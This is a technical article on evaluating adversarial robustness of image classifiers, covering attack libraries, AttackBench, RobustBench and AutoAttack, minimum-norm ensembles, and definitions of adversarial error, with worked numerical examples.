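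Attack libraries settled the open choices differently. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) describes an L-BFGS attack that penalises the squared L2 length and searches over the constant. If the user names no target label, the code first runs a simple gradient attack and targets the wrong label it produces. This avoids a separate search for every label, but the nearest border may belong to a different label. CleverHans also minimises squared L2, and its documentation describes the attack as targeted.

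| | Szegedy and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Foolbox | CleverHans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size penalised | L2 | L1 | squared L2 | squared L2 |
| Loss | for a wrong label | score of the correct class | for a wrong label | cross-entropy for a wrong label |
| Constant | line search | fixed at 10⁻⁶ | line search | five search steps from 0.01 |
| Target label | chosen in advance | none | user's choice, or from a gradient attack | user's choice |

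Penalising the perturbation's length has the same best possible result as penalising its square, since the shortest perturbation also has the smallest squared length. But the two versions work with different constants, so a constant chosen for one can't be reused in the other.

Another library's version, MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs* (2019), combines L2 distance with cross-entropy. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* gives a recipe that moves c in the wrong direction, so programming it as written would produce yet another version.

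### Settings inside the optimiser

Few papers list the optimiser's settings. By default, the L-BFGS-B optimiser in SciPy, a scientific library, keeps 10 pairs of past steps and gradients and allows up to 15,000 iterations. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 pairs and allowed 150 iterations, while CleverHans allows 1,000. A run that reaches its iteration limit returns the perturbation it has at that point.

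SciPy's rule for stopping early can also make the result depend on the hardware. By default, the optimiser stops when an iteration improves the objective by less than about 2 parts in a billion. Most neural networks compute in 32-bit arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers near 1 differ by about 120 parts in a billion. A 32-bit loss can't show an improvement as small as SciPy's threshold, so the run may end when rounding errors hide further progress. Those errors can differ between processors and between software versions.

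CleverHans uses a batch size of one by default, so it attacks one image at a time. Raising the batch size to save time may also change the distances, if the code then treats the whole batch as one optimisation problem.

### What shared code was meant to fix

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot explain that they created CleverHans to prevent weak home-made attacks and defences from making the methods tested against them look strong. They add that published results are comparable only if they were produced with the same version of the library in similar computing environments.

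They also write that high accuracy against a CleverHans attack "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". This goes too far because, as an earlier part of the same article explains, a model that withstands the fast gradient sign method may still fail against a slower attack that uses an optimiser. Shared code can rule out a programming error in one group's own version of an attack, but the attack method may still be weak.

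The library's history supports this objection. Bug fixes in version 1.0.0 invalidated earlier benchmark figures. According to release notes copied by Safety CLI, a service that tracks software packages, many attacks became stronger in version 3, and results from 2.x should not be compared with those from 3.x. Some models that looked robust under version 2 may therefore have looked weaker under version 3. The next release fixed a bug in the setting for PGD's budget, so even a small update could change a fixed-budget score.

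Shared code for the L-BFGS attack came late. CleverHans seems to have had no implementation until January 2018, more than four years after the original paper, when 谢 (2018) offered one on the developers' mailing list in *implementation of L-BFGS based attack*.

In Foolbox, which differs in what it aims to standardise, Rauber and colleagues consider the average size of the smallest perturbations the most comparable measure of robustness and recommend estimating it with as many attacks as possible.

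Foolbox tunes its attacks automatically. The user doesn't set a budget for its fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and then looks for the smallest step that changes the model's answer. In CleverHans, an attack with the same name takes one step of a fixed size, 0.3 by default, and the user then counts how many images it fools. Foolbox's approach removes a choice that two groups could make differently. But for attacks with several settings, Foolbox tunes only some of them, to save computation, and leaves the rest at default values that may suit one model better than another.

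Rauber and colleagues ask users to report:

- the version of Foolbox
- the set of input images
- the attacks
- any settings that differ from the defaults
- the criterion for success
- the distance measure.

Foolbox's version numbers also indicate whether benchmark results may have changed. In a version number such as 1.3.2, the last digit changes only for fixes that don't affect results, while a change in the middle digit may affect them. Two scores are comparable only if the first two digits match. If the version and the defaults are known, this list covers most of the details that an L-BFGS score alone doesn't provide. It doesn't cover failed searches or whether the score is a mean or a median, although Foolbox's own definition uses the mean.

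### How AttackBench compares implementations

By 2024 there were several attack libraries, and most popular attacks existed in more than one version. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to find out which attacks, and which versions, come closest to the smallest perturbation. An earlier benchmark, DeepSec, had run 16 attacks against 13 defences, but it used a single arbitrary perturbation budget and drew heavy criticism for flawed implementations.

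AttackBench covers 102 implementations from six libraries and from the attacks' original code. The text counts 20 different attacks, though the accompanying list has 22. The targets were five CIFAR-10 classifiers, with all the test images, and four ImageNet classifiers, with 5,000 images. (There is a discrepancy in the number of experiments too. The paper gives a total of 815, but 102 implementations on five models and 35 on four add up to 650.)

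A wrapper around the model counts each attack's queries. Once an attack has used its 2,000 queries for an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish running but gets no more information about the model. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation from any point in the run, because some attack code returns the last perturbation it tried, even if an earlier one was smaller.

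Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search to produce a distance. AttackBench starts with a standard budget, such as 1 for L2 or 1/255 for L-infinity. It doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success until it has a lower and an upper limit, then narrows the interval between them. The search takes ten runs, which share the 2,000 queries.

To make sure later users test the same images, AttackBench identifies each one by a hash, a short code computed from its contents. A changed image gets a different code.

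### The optimality index

AttackBench scores each attack by how close its robustness–perturbation curve comes to the best known one. To build the best curve, it takes the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found for each image. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this curve reaches zero, and A the model's ordinary accuracy. Then

optimality = (A·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A·ε₀ − area under the best curve),

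with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. The published formula has ρ(ε₀), the robust accuracy at ε₀, in place of A. This must be a misprint, because that value is zero for the best curve, and the text describes the quantity as the clean accuracy.

Optimality is the ratio of two sums. The numerator adds up how far the attack's distance is below ε₀ for each image the model originally gets right, counting zero when the distance isn't below ε₀. The denominator is the same sum for the best distances.

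The two-input model already gets one of the four inputs from the first section wrong. The best distances for the other three are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.286, so ε₀ is 0.286. Suppose an attack finds 0.12, 0.2 and 0.4. The first two are below ε₀ by 0.166 and 0.086, and the third counts as 0 because it is above ε₀, for a total of 0.251. The best distances give 0.186, 0.086 and 0, for a total of 0.271. The attack's optimality is 0.251/0.271, or about 93%.

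The example also shows a weakness of the index, which leaves out everything beyond ε₀. The attack's worst result, 0.4 where 0.286 was possible, therefore does not lower its score. A single image also sets ε₀. If a fifth input had a smallest distance of 2, and the attack found it exactly, the optimality would rise to 97.5% with no improvement on the other inputs. A few unusually robust images can therefore raise every attack's score towards 100% and make the differences look small.

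An attack's overall score is its average optimality over all the models for a dataset. The score is relative to the other attacks in the collection, so adding a better attack later would lower the scores of the existing ones. A score of 98% doesn't mean that the distances are within 2% of the true minimum.

### The ranking

These are the two best attacks for each norm on CIFAR-10, and the lowest score in the paper's list of the worst implementations, which doesn't cover L0:

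| Norm | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | – |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD in ART, 25.6% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | BIM in ART, 22.6% |
| L-infinity | APGD_t, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Brendel–Bethge in Foolbox, 32% |

(ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another library. PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack. BIM repeats the fast gradient sign step many times, and APGD_t runs APGD against several wrong labels and keeps the best result.)

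On ImageNet, σ-zero, DDN and APGD_t again led under L0, L2 and L-infinity, and APGD overtook PDPGD under L1. APGD's strong results are surprising because it is a fixed-budget attack and splits its queries across ten runs. Nearly all the leading attacks choose a step without using the gradient's length, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

Some of the people behind AttackBench also developed σ-zero, FMN, DDN and AdvLib, a library that supplied many of the best implementations. This doesn't make the results wrong, because anyone can check the perturbations, as with FAB. But the rules may favor these attacks. A standard σ-zero run of 1,000 steps uses exactly the 2,000 queries allowed, while most versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack take 10,000 steps for each constant by default, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it. They chose the limit because many earlier studies had used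 1,000 steps, which they consider enough for convergence. They left all other settings at their defaults, so a low rank may reflect poor defaults rather than a poor method.

The average also hides large differences between models. Under L0, FMN came second on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 87.5%, while an attack called VFGA scored 66.9%. On a classifier with a certified defence, VFGA scored 94.3% and FMN 84.5%. If one group tested only the first model and another tested only the second, they would rank the two attacks in opposite order.

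### The same attack in different libraries

The gaps between versions of one attack were often much larger than the gaps between leading attacks:

| Attack | Norm and dataset | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | L1, CIFAR-10 | original, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| APGD | L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | original and AdvLib, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| EAD | L1, CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 70% | ART, 53.3% |
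| APGD | L2, ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9% | original, 36.2% |
| APGD | L-infinity, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97% | original, 39.1% |

Cinà and colleagues inspected the code to find out why. ART's version of APGD starts from five random points by default, while the others start from one. AttackBench allows about 200 queries for each of ten runs, but five starts can use up to 1,000 queries per run and reach the total limit after two runs. The search then ends before it has tried the smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, the results differed mainly because the original code used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used a loss based on the gaps between class scores.

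Five starts make sense for someone with plenty of queries, and the original code has always used cross-entropy, so neither choice is a bug. Yet under this limit, a group that ran ART's version would rate the same model as far more robust than a group that ran the original would. The first group could not have spotted the problem from the success rate, because ART's APGD still fooled the models on 98.8% of the images under L1, but with perturbations that were much too large. Always using the original code isn't a reliable solution either, since it did well on CIFAR-10 but badly on ImageNet.

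The paper also reports five programming errors. The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point. DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library can look up a class that doesn't exist, and Foolbox's FMN can crash under L0. Problems that don't cause a crash are harder to notice. Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack ran to the end but succeeded on only 38% of the CIFAR-10 images under L1. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should succeed on every image, so this result suggests a fault in the code or in how someone applied it. In the comparison by Pintor and colleagues, the same attack had been among the fastest.

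AttackBench does not include L-BFGS, although CleverHans and the 2017 version of Foolbox both did. With CleverHans's defaults, L-BFGS could use 10,000 queries for a single target label, five times AttackBench's limit of 2,000. The most similar attack that AttackBench tested is Carlini–Wagner, and no version of it reached the top five under any norm. Carlini–Wagner might do better with more queries, but with 2,000, an attack that doesn't have to search for a constant seems to be the better choice.

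## Is a smallest distance a better yardstick than accuracy at a fixed budget?

Anyone who has the smallest perturbation for every test image can compute both scores. Most comparisons of robust models still report only accuracy at one or two budgets. This has advantages, but a slightly different budget could reverse the ranking of two models.

### What a fixed budget settles

A budget makes a claim of robustness possible to refute. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone proposing a defence to state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If researchers claim that a defence withstands L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, a successful perturbation of length 1.4 refutes the claim and one of length 1.6 doesn't.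 An average distance of 1.5 doesn't guarantee any particular distance for an individual input.

A fixed budget also tolerates an imprecise search. One successful perturbation within the budget proves that the model fails on that image, and it doesn't matter whether a smaller one exists. Suppose an attack overshoots every true minimum by 10%. The mean distance is then 10% too high, but robust accuracy at ε is wrong only for images whose true distance lies between 0.91ε and ε. (An image on which the attack fails remains unsettled under either score.)

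Fixed-budget attacks can also be simpler. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) calls the Carlini–Wagner attack too complicated and considers PGD better because it is simpler. Each refinement in the Carlini–Wagner attack improved the result by only about 5%. This criticism applies less to DDN and FMN, which have no constant to search for. Carlini also notes that real attackers often don't need to stay close to an existing input, which limits both yardsticks.

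### RobustBench and AutoAttack

The biggest practical advantage of a fixed budget is that it gives a common ranking of models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests every model with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack. The set contains FAB, two versions of APGD with different losses, and Square, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

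AutoAttack uses few queries on weak models because its first attack succeeds on most images. Scionis and colleagues measured about 195 queries per image on a model where AutoAttack succeeded on every image, and 7,566 on one that kept 77.1% accuracy. These figures imply that an image takes roughly 9,800 queries when all four attacks fail.

A shared budget makes progress easy to follow. In the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, an influential adversarially trained network from 2018 keeps 44.04% accuracy, while the top entry, from 2024, keeps 73.71%. Seven entries used a slightly different budget of 7.9/255.

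A bigger problem is that a defence can resist these four attacks without being robust. RobustBench therefore also lists the best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any credible evaluation has found. Three CIFAR-10 entries that add a component to an existing robust model show why this matters:

| Added component | Original model, best known | With the addition, by AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
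|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the fourth-placed model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seemed to improve the model when tested with AutoAttack, but the best known figures are all lower than the original model's. The stronger attack on MeanSparse was APGD with an approximate gradient, because the component's own gradient was of little use to an attack. For the Neural ODE block, evaluators also tried perturbations that they had found on the original model. RobustBench shows the same pattern for MeanSparse on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The original model's figure there is 42.66%, and with MeanSparse it is 44.78% by AutoAttack but 42.25% by the best known attack.

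### Where the leaderboard stands in late 2026

The top of the RobustBench leaderboard has hardly changed since 2024. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models in its four main tracks, none newer than 2024. It names a MeanSparse model as the most robust in every track because it uses the AutoAttack column. RobustBench ranks models by best known accuracy, so the original models come first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same leaders on those two datasets and a Swin-L network as first on ImageNet.

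Two papers from autumn 2026 report higher CIFAR-10 accuracies on the same kind of test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a network with random behaviour, and *DIGN* (2026) reports 76.11% for a method that adds noise. These figures aren't directly comparable with the leader's 73.71%. RobustBench excludes models that use randomness because its standard attacks can't evaluate them reliably. The first paper did use a version of AutoAttack for random models, which averages gradients over 20 random draws. But the MeanSparse results are a good reason to wait for attacks designed for these defences.

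Researchers also still use RobustBench as a source of models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) took 17 ImageNet classifiers from it.

### When the order depends on epsilon

A common ranking is only as good as the budget behind it, and the usual budgets are mostly conventions. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers from three major conferences and found that 12 reported results for a single budget. They then tested five CIFAR-10 classifiers at three L-infinity budgets, all within the range that such papers use. Converted from error rates, the robust accuracies were:

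| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | **62%** | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | **43%** | **27%** |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. A paper that proposed any of the top three methods could have chosen a budget at which its method ranked above at least one of the others. Dong and colleagues found similar reversals among their 16 defences, and the order could also change with the number of attack steps.

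Risse and colleagues also proved that this can happen to any degree. For any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, one can construct data and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and the second is more robust at every budget in the other. A robustness–perturbation curve can never rise, but it can fall in steps of any size, so two curves can cross many times.

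Testing at a single budget can also favor models trained for that budget alone. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, Risse and colleagues found that the curves of models trained for an L-infinity budget of 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1. They suggest this may be overfitting to the budget. If training moves the border between classes to just past 0.1, accuracy at 0.1 is high even though slightly larger perturbations succeed.

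*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing single-budget scores with the full curve across budgets. One set of runs with a minimum-norm attack is enough to draw it. The curves show where two models change rank, but someone still has to decide which budgets matter.

It doesn't remove the choice of norm either. Compare the two-input model from the first section, g = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.2, with a second model, h = 5x₁ − 2. At the input (0.8, 0.7) both scores are 2. The smallest distances are:

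| Model | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.286 |
| h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first model is more robust under L1, the second is more robust under L-infinity, and they tie under L2. MultiRobustBench deals with both choices by testing CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It ranks the models separately by average and worst-case performance.

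### What an average distance hides

Replacing the curve with an average distance loses information too. Suppose two models classify the same 100 images correctly, with these L-infinity distances in units of 1/255:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distances | 10 for 90 images, 0.1 for 10 images | 8 for all 100 images |
| Mean distance | 9.01 | 8 |
| Median distance | 10 | 8 |
| Robust accuracy at 1/255 | 90% | 100% |
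| Robust accuracy at 9/255 | 90% | 0% |
| Budget that breaks 5% of images | 0.1 | 8 |

Model A's smallest adversarial distances have a higher mean and median than model B's, but an almost invisible change makes model A misclassify a tenth of its images. Someone who has to defend against tiny perturbations should choose B.

The last row of the table would reveal the problem with a single number. It is a low percentile of the distances, so computing it takes no extra attack runs.

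Carlini and colleagues (2019) recommend drawing the whole curve, up to a budget at which the attack succeeds on every image. If the attack has no size limit, they recommend the mean or median distance as the single number to report. The success rate of such an attack should always be 100%, so it is informative only if the paper counts every perturbation above a stated size as a failure.

They also recommend combining attacks image by image. If one attack breaks half the images and another breaks the other half, each alone leaves robust accuracy at 50%, but together they reduce it to zero. Comparing the two attacks' averages would miss this.

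The curve can also reveal a faulty attack. The attack's success rate must not fall as the budget grows, and no model can do better than guessing at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, because that is enough to turn any image solid grey. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a median smallest perturbation larger than that means the search has failed.

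This advice supports using both yardsticks for different purposes. If the threat model limits the perturbation size, accuracy at that limit is the right score. If nobody knows the limit, as in most comparisons of models, the curve is better than either summary, and a low percentile should accompany any average.

### Choosing a set of minimum-norm attacks

Until recently, there was no counterpart to AutoAttack for measuring smallest distances. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis et al., July 2026) offers one, an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks that keeps the smallest perturbation any of them finds for each image.

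They pooled seven attack methods, including targeted runs and random restarts, and recorded how each run's distances shrank as it used more queries. Running the whole pool to the end gives what they call the attack frontier, the lowest curve these attacks can produce for a model. The task is to get close to the frontier with a limited number of queries. They measure closeness with AttackBench's optimality index, averaged over a set of models.

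A greedy algorithm chooses the ensemble:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each attack, consider raising its allowance to a higher level (100, 200 and so on, up to 1,000 queries).
3. Divide the resulting gain in average optimality by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the change with the highest ratio, and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing helps.

For example, suppose optimality is 90%. One attack would raise it to 96% using 600 queries, and another would raise it to 93% using 100. The algorithm picks the second attack because it gains 0.03 percentage points per query, compared with 0.01 for the first. It then recalculates the first attack's gain, which may have shrunk if both attacks find the same perturbations.

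The best single attack need not be in the best ensemble, because attacks that are weaker on average can still find perturbations that the rest of the ensemble misses. DDN led AttackBench's L2 ranking on both datasets, but the algorithm gave it no queries in any L2 ensemble.

Scionis and colleagues used 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They built the ensembles using 17 of the defences and tested them on the other 13. The ensembles come in three sizes, with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger one extends the smaller one. Average optimality on the 13 test defences was always within 0.4 percentage points of that on the 17, so the choice of attacks carries over to new models, at least of similar kinds.

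### The comparison with AutoAttack

AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. The table shows on how many of the 13 held-out defences the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack. "Whole curve" compares optimality, and "One budget" compares robust accuracy at a standard budget, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

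| Norm | Whole curve: 4,000 queries | 8,000 | 12,000 | One budget: 4,000 queries | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| L-infinity | 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The whole-curve comparison somewhat favours the ensembles. The algorithm chose them to maximise this index, and straight lines between ten points run above a curve wherever it flattens out as it falls, which makes AutoAttack look weaker. The single-budget comparison has neither problem, but it gives a clear result only for L2, where the largest ensemble reduced accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack. On one ImageNet model, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. The ensemble's average advantage was 0.6 points under L1, while AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points under L-infinity, the norm that most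 of the leaderboard uses.

The number of queries matters too. The largest ensemble uses more than AutoAttack needed for any of the 30 defences. Even the smallest uses more than AutoAttack did on the five held-out ImageNet models under L2, which took between 372 and 3,231 queries per image. But AutoAttack's queries give accuracy at one budget, and repeating the test at ten budgets multiplies the number. The ensembles give the whole curve. (They also cover L0, for which AutoAttack has no version in this comparison.)

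Because the ensembles are nested, a tester can sometimes stop early. More queries can't increase the distances, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, the new model will rank as less robust under the full ensemble. A stronger attack might still lower the older model's curve and change the ranking.

### The Defence Optimality Index

To rank models without choosing ε, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with an imaginary best model. For each image, they take the largest of the smallest distances that the ensemble found across all the models. The curve for these distances is the defence frontier. Then

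Defence Optimality Index = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier,

with both areas measured from 0 to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero.

Since the area under a complete curve equals the mean distance, the index is the model's mean distance divided by the frontier's. For models A and B, the frontier's distance is 10 for 90 images and 8 for the other 10, so its mean is 9.8. Model A scores 9.01/9.8, or 92%, and B scores 8/9.8, or 82%. The index removes the choice of ε but, like the mean, hides A's ten fragile images. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a model is more robust at small or large perturbations, and suggest looking at the curve as well.

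The index and accuracy at a single budget can rank models differently. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, a model trained with extra synthetic images (C19) kept 70.3% accuracy at the standard budget of 0.5, while one trained against three norms at once (C9) kept 58.9%. But C9's accuracy falls more slowly as the budget grows and overtakes C19's at a larger budget, and its index is slightly higher (60.4% against 59.5%).

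Such crossings affect most of the ranking. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by AutoAttack at ten different budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2, and all 10 ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under L-infinity. The budgets span a wide range, including some at which few images are still robust and small differences can change the order, so these figures don't show that a slightly different standard budget would reorder the whole leaderboard.

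The ranking by the index hardly depends on the number of queries. Six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset gave the same order with all three ensembles. It depends heavily on the norm, as these CIFAR-10 ranks show:

| Model | Norm in training | L0 rank | L1 rank | L2 rank | L-infinity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C16 | L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C8 | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C11 | L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
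| C6 | L-infinity | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

Each of these models ranks first under the norm used in its training, so a ranking under a single norm partly reflects which threat each model's developers had in mind.

The scores also depend on the pool of models. Adding a very robust model raises the frontier and lowers every other model's index, so Scionis and colleagues published a fixed pool for later comparisons. The order of the existing models can't change, though, because their mean distances are all divided by the same number.

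The pool of attacks is a more serious limitation, since a new attack might shorten one model's distances much more than another's. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that such attacks don't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack at least includes the gradient-free Square attack as a check. A model with masked gradients could therefore get a high index without being robust, and it would also raise the frontier for all the others.

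An extra 1/255 of distance raises the index by the same amount whether an image's smallest perturbation is tiny or already very large. But a very large perturbation may change the image's true class, in which case a model that keeps its original answer is wrong.

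## When is a changed answer a true mistake?

The L-BFGS search counts a perturbation as successful when f(x + r) = l, meaning the model now gives the chosen wrong label. *DeepFool* likewise defines robustness by the smallest perturbation that changes the model's estimated label. But a changed answer is a mistake only if the perturbed image's correct label is still the same as the original's, and neither method checks that.

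Szegedy and colleagues state in their introduction that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". This assumption was reasonable for most of their images, since they describe the adversarial versions as hard to tell from the originals by eye. But it becomes weaker as models become more robust and the perturbations that change their answers get larger.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives a reason to assume that very small perturbations leave the true class unchanged. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits and discard finer detail, so a classifier should not respond to a change below that precision, at least when the classes are well separated. This argument applies only to changes smaller than one 8-bit step, which is about 0.004 on a 0–1 scale. The average distortions from 2013 were larger, at 0.0065 on AlexNet and at least 0.058 on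 MNIST, and the sign method's budget of 0.25 is about 64 steps. The argument therefore doesn't show whether perturbations of these sizes preserve the true class.

### A faulty model that outscores a perfect one

A classifier with a single input shows what can go wrong. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let the true class be "positive" above 0.5 and "negative" below it. The test input is x = 0.9, so the correct answer is "positive". Compare three models, each of which answers "positive" above its own threshold:

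- Model A switches at 0.6, so the smallest perturbation that changes its answer has size 0.3. The true class at 0.6 is still positive, and the new answer is a true mistake.
- A perfect model switches at 0.5, at a distance of 0.4. The true class changes at the same point, so the new answer is correct.
- Model B switches at 0.4, at a distance of 0.5. The true class there is negative, so the new answer is correct. But B is wrong everywhere between 0.4 and 0.5, where it still answers "positive".

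A minimum-norm benchmark ranks B first, the perfect model second and A last. It misses B's mistakes because they occur at points where B's answer hasn't changed yet.

Averaging over a whole test set doesn't fix this. If the test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and inputs that a model already gets wrong count as distance 0, then A and B both have a mean distance of 0.255, while the perfect model has 0.25. The two faulty models score slightly higher because their borders are off-center, and an off-center border is farther from the inputs on average than one in the middle.

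### Four definitions of an adversarial error

Researchers have not settled on one definition. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that there is no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk, which is roughly the error rate under attack, and that this makes approaches hard to compare. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare the model's new answer with. Write f for the model's answer, T for the true class, x for the original input and x′ for the perturbed one. An attack succeeds

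- under the prediction-change definition if f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- under the corrupted-instance definition if f(x′) ≠ T(x)
- under the error-region definition if f(x′) ≠ T(x′).

A changed answer is a true mistake only if it differs from the correct answer for the new input. DeepFool compares the new answer with the model's original answer, while robust accuracy at a fixed budget compares it with the original label. These two comparisons are equivalent when the model classified the original input correctly.

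Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a stricter definition. They compare the model with a base classifier, which for images is human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if the base classifier gives x and x′ the same class, and the model agrees with it on x but not on x′. If the model was already wrong on x, they count this as an ordinary error.

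For the test input 0.9, and with the true class as the base classifier, the smallest successful perturbations are:

| Definition | Model A | Perfect model | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted instance | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Error region | 0.3 | none | 0.4 |
| Suggala and colleagues | 0.3 | none | none |

Under the error-region definition, B's distance falls to 0.4, because just below 0.5 the true class is negative and B still outputs "positive". The definition by Suggala and colleagues doesn't count this mistake, since the perturbation has changed the true class. It does count B's mistakes when the attack starts from a point whose true class is negative, such as x = 0.2, where a perturbation of 0.2 is enough to make B wrong.

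A fixed budget has the same problem as a smallest distance. If the inputs are again evenly spread and the budget is 0.2, an attacker succeeds on 40% of them against all three models under each of the first two definitions, so the perfect model gets the same score as the faulty ones. Under the error-region definition, the attacker succeeds on 50% of inputs against A and B and 0% against the perfect model. Under the strictest definition, these rates are 20% and 0%.

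Diochnos and colleagues point out that a perfect classifier has infinite robustness under the error-region definition, because no perturbation can make it wrong. Under the other two definitions, the same classifier can still have a high risk and a small average distance.

### When the definitions agree

All four definitions agree if the model is right about the original input and the true class stays the same for every perturbed input the attacker can reach. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity".

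If only the second condition holds, a changed answer can be a correction. Model A wrongly answers "negative" at x = 0.58, and a perturbation of just over 0.02 changes the answer to "positive", which is correct. The prediction-change definition counts this as a successful attack, while the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions give the input a distance of 0 because the model was wrong before the perturbation.

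Applying truth proximity to a smallest-perturbation score requires knowing the distance D from each input to the nearest input of a different true class. If the model was right at x and its answer changes at a distance below D, the new answer must be a true mistake. At D or beyond, the new answer may be right or wrong. In the example, D is 0.4 for x = 0.9, so A's distance of 0.3 proves a mistake, while the other two distances don't.

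A model with a distance above D also makes mistakes. Some input at distance D, or just beyond it, has a different true class, and a model that still gives its original answer there is wrong about that input. Model B's distance of 0.5 therefore proves that B makes mistakes. Beyond D, a larger minimum-norm score is evidence of a fault and should not raise a model's rank.

The practical difficulty is that nobody has a formula for the true class of a photograph. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, show where this affects the attack. Let k be the class that the model gives the original input, f_l the model's score for class l, and g_l the score from an "oracle" that always gives the true class. Their ideal attack looks for a perturbation r with

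f_k(x + r) − max f_l(x + r) < 0 and g_k(x + r) − max g_l(x + r) > 0,

where each maximum is over all classes l other than k. The first condition makes the model's answer change, and the second keeps the oracle's answer the same.

Since the oracle's scores are unknown, Balda and colleagues replace the second condition with a limit on size, ‖r‖ ≤ ε. A perturbation within that limit may be too small to change the answer, in which case an attack can satisfy only one of the two conditions. The fast gradient sign method keeps the size limit and may fail to change the answer. DeepFool and L-BFGS drop the limit and try to find the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, which may be large enough to see. The size limit was the only substitute for knowing the true class, so these two methods have no condition that checks whether the true class has changed.

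### How far apart the definitions can be

Diochnos and colleagues measured the gap on a learning problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a string of bits, and all strings are equally likely. The true class is "yes" if every bit in a certain set is 1. The model uses a rule of the same form but may have the wrong set. The size of a perturbation is the number of bits it flips, or its L0 norm.

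For a model that checks k switches, the average distance under the prediction-change definition is exactly k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ, whatever the true rule is. On average, half of the k switches are off, and the attacker has to turn all of those on to get a "yes". The 2⁻ᵏ term covers the case where all k are already on, so that flipping one of them is enough to change the answer. Under the error-region definition, the average distance of any imperfect model is at most 1 plus the number of switches in the model's rule or the true rule, whichever is shorter.

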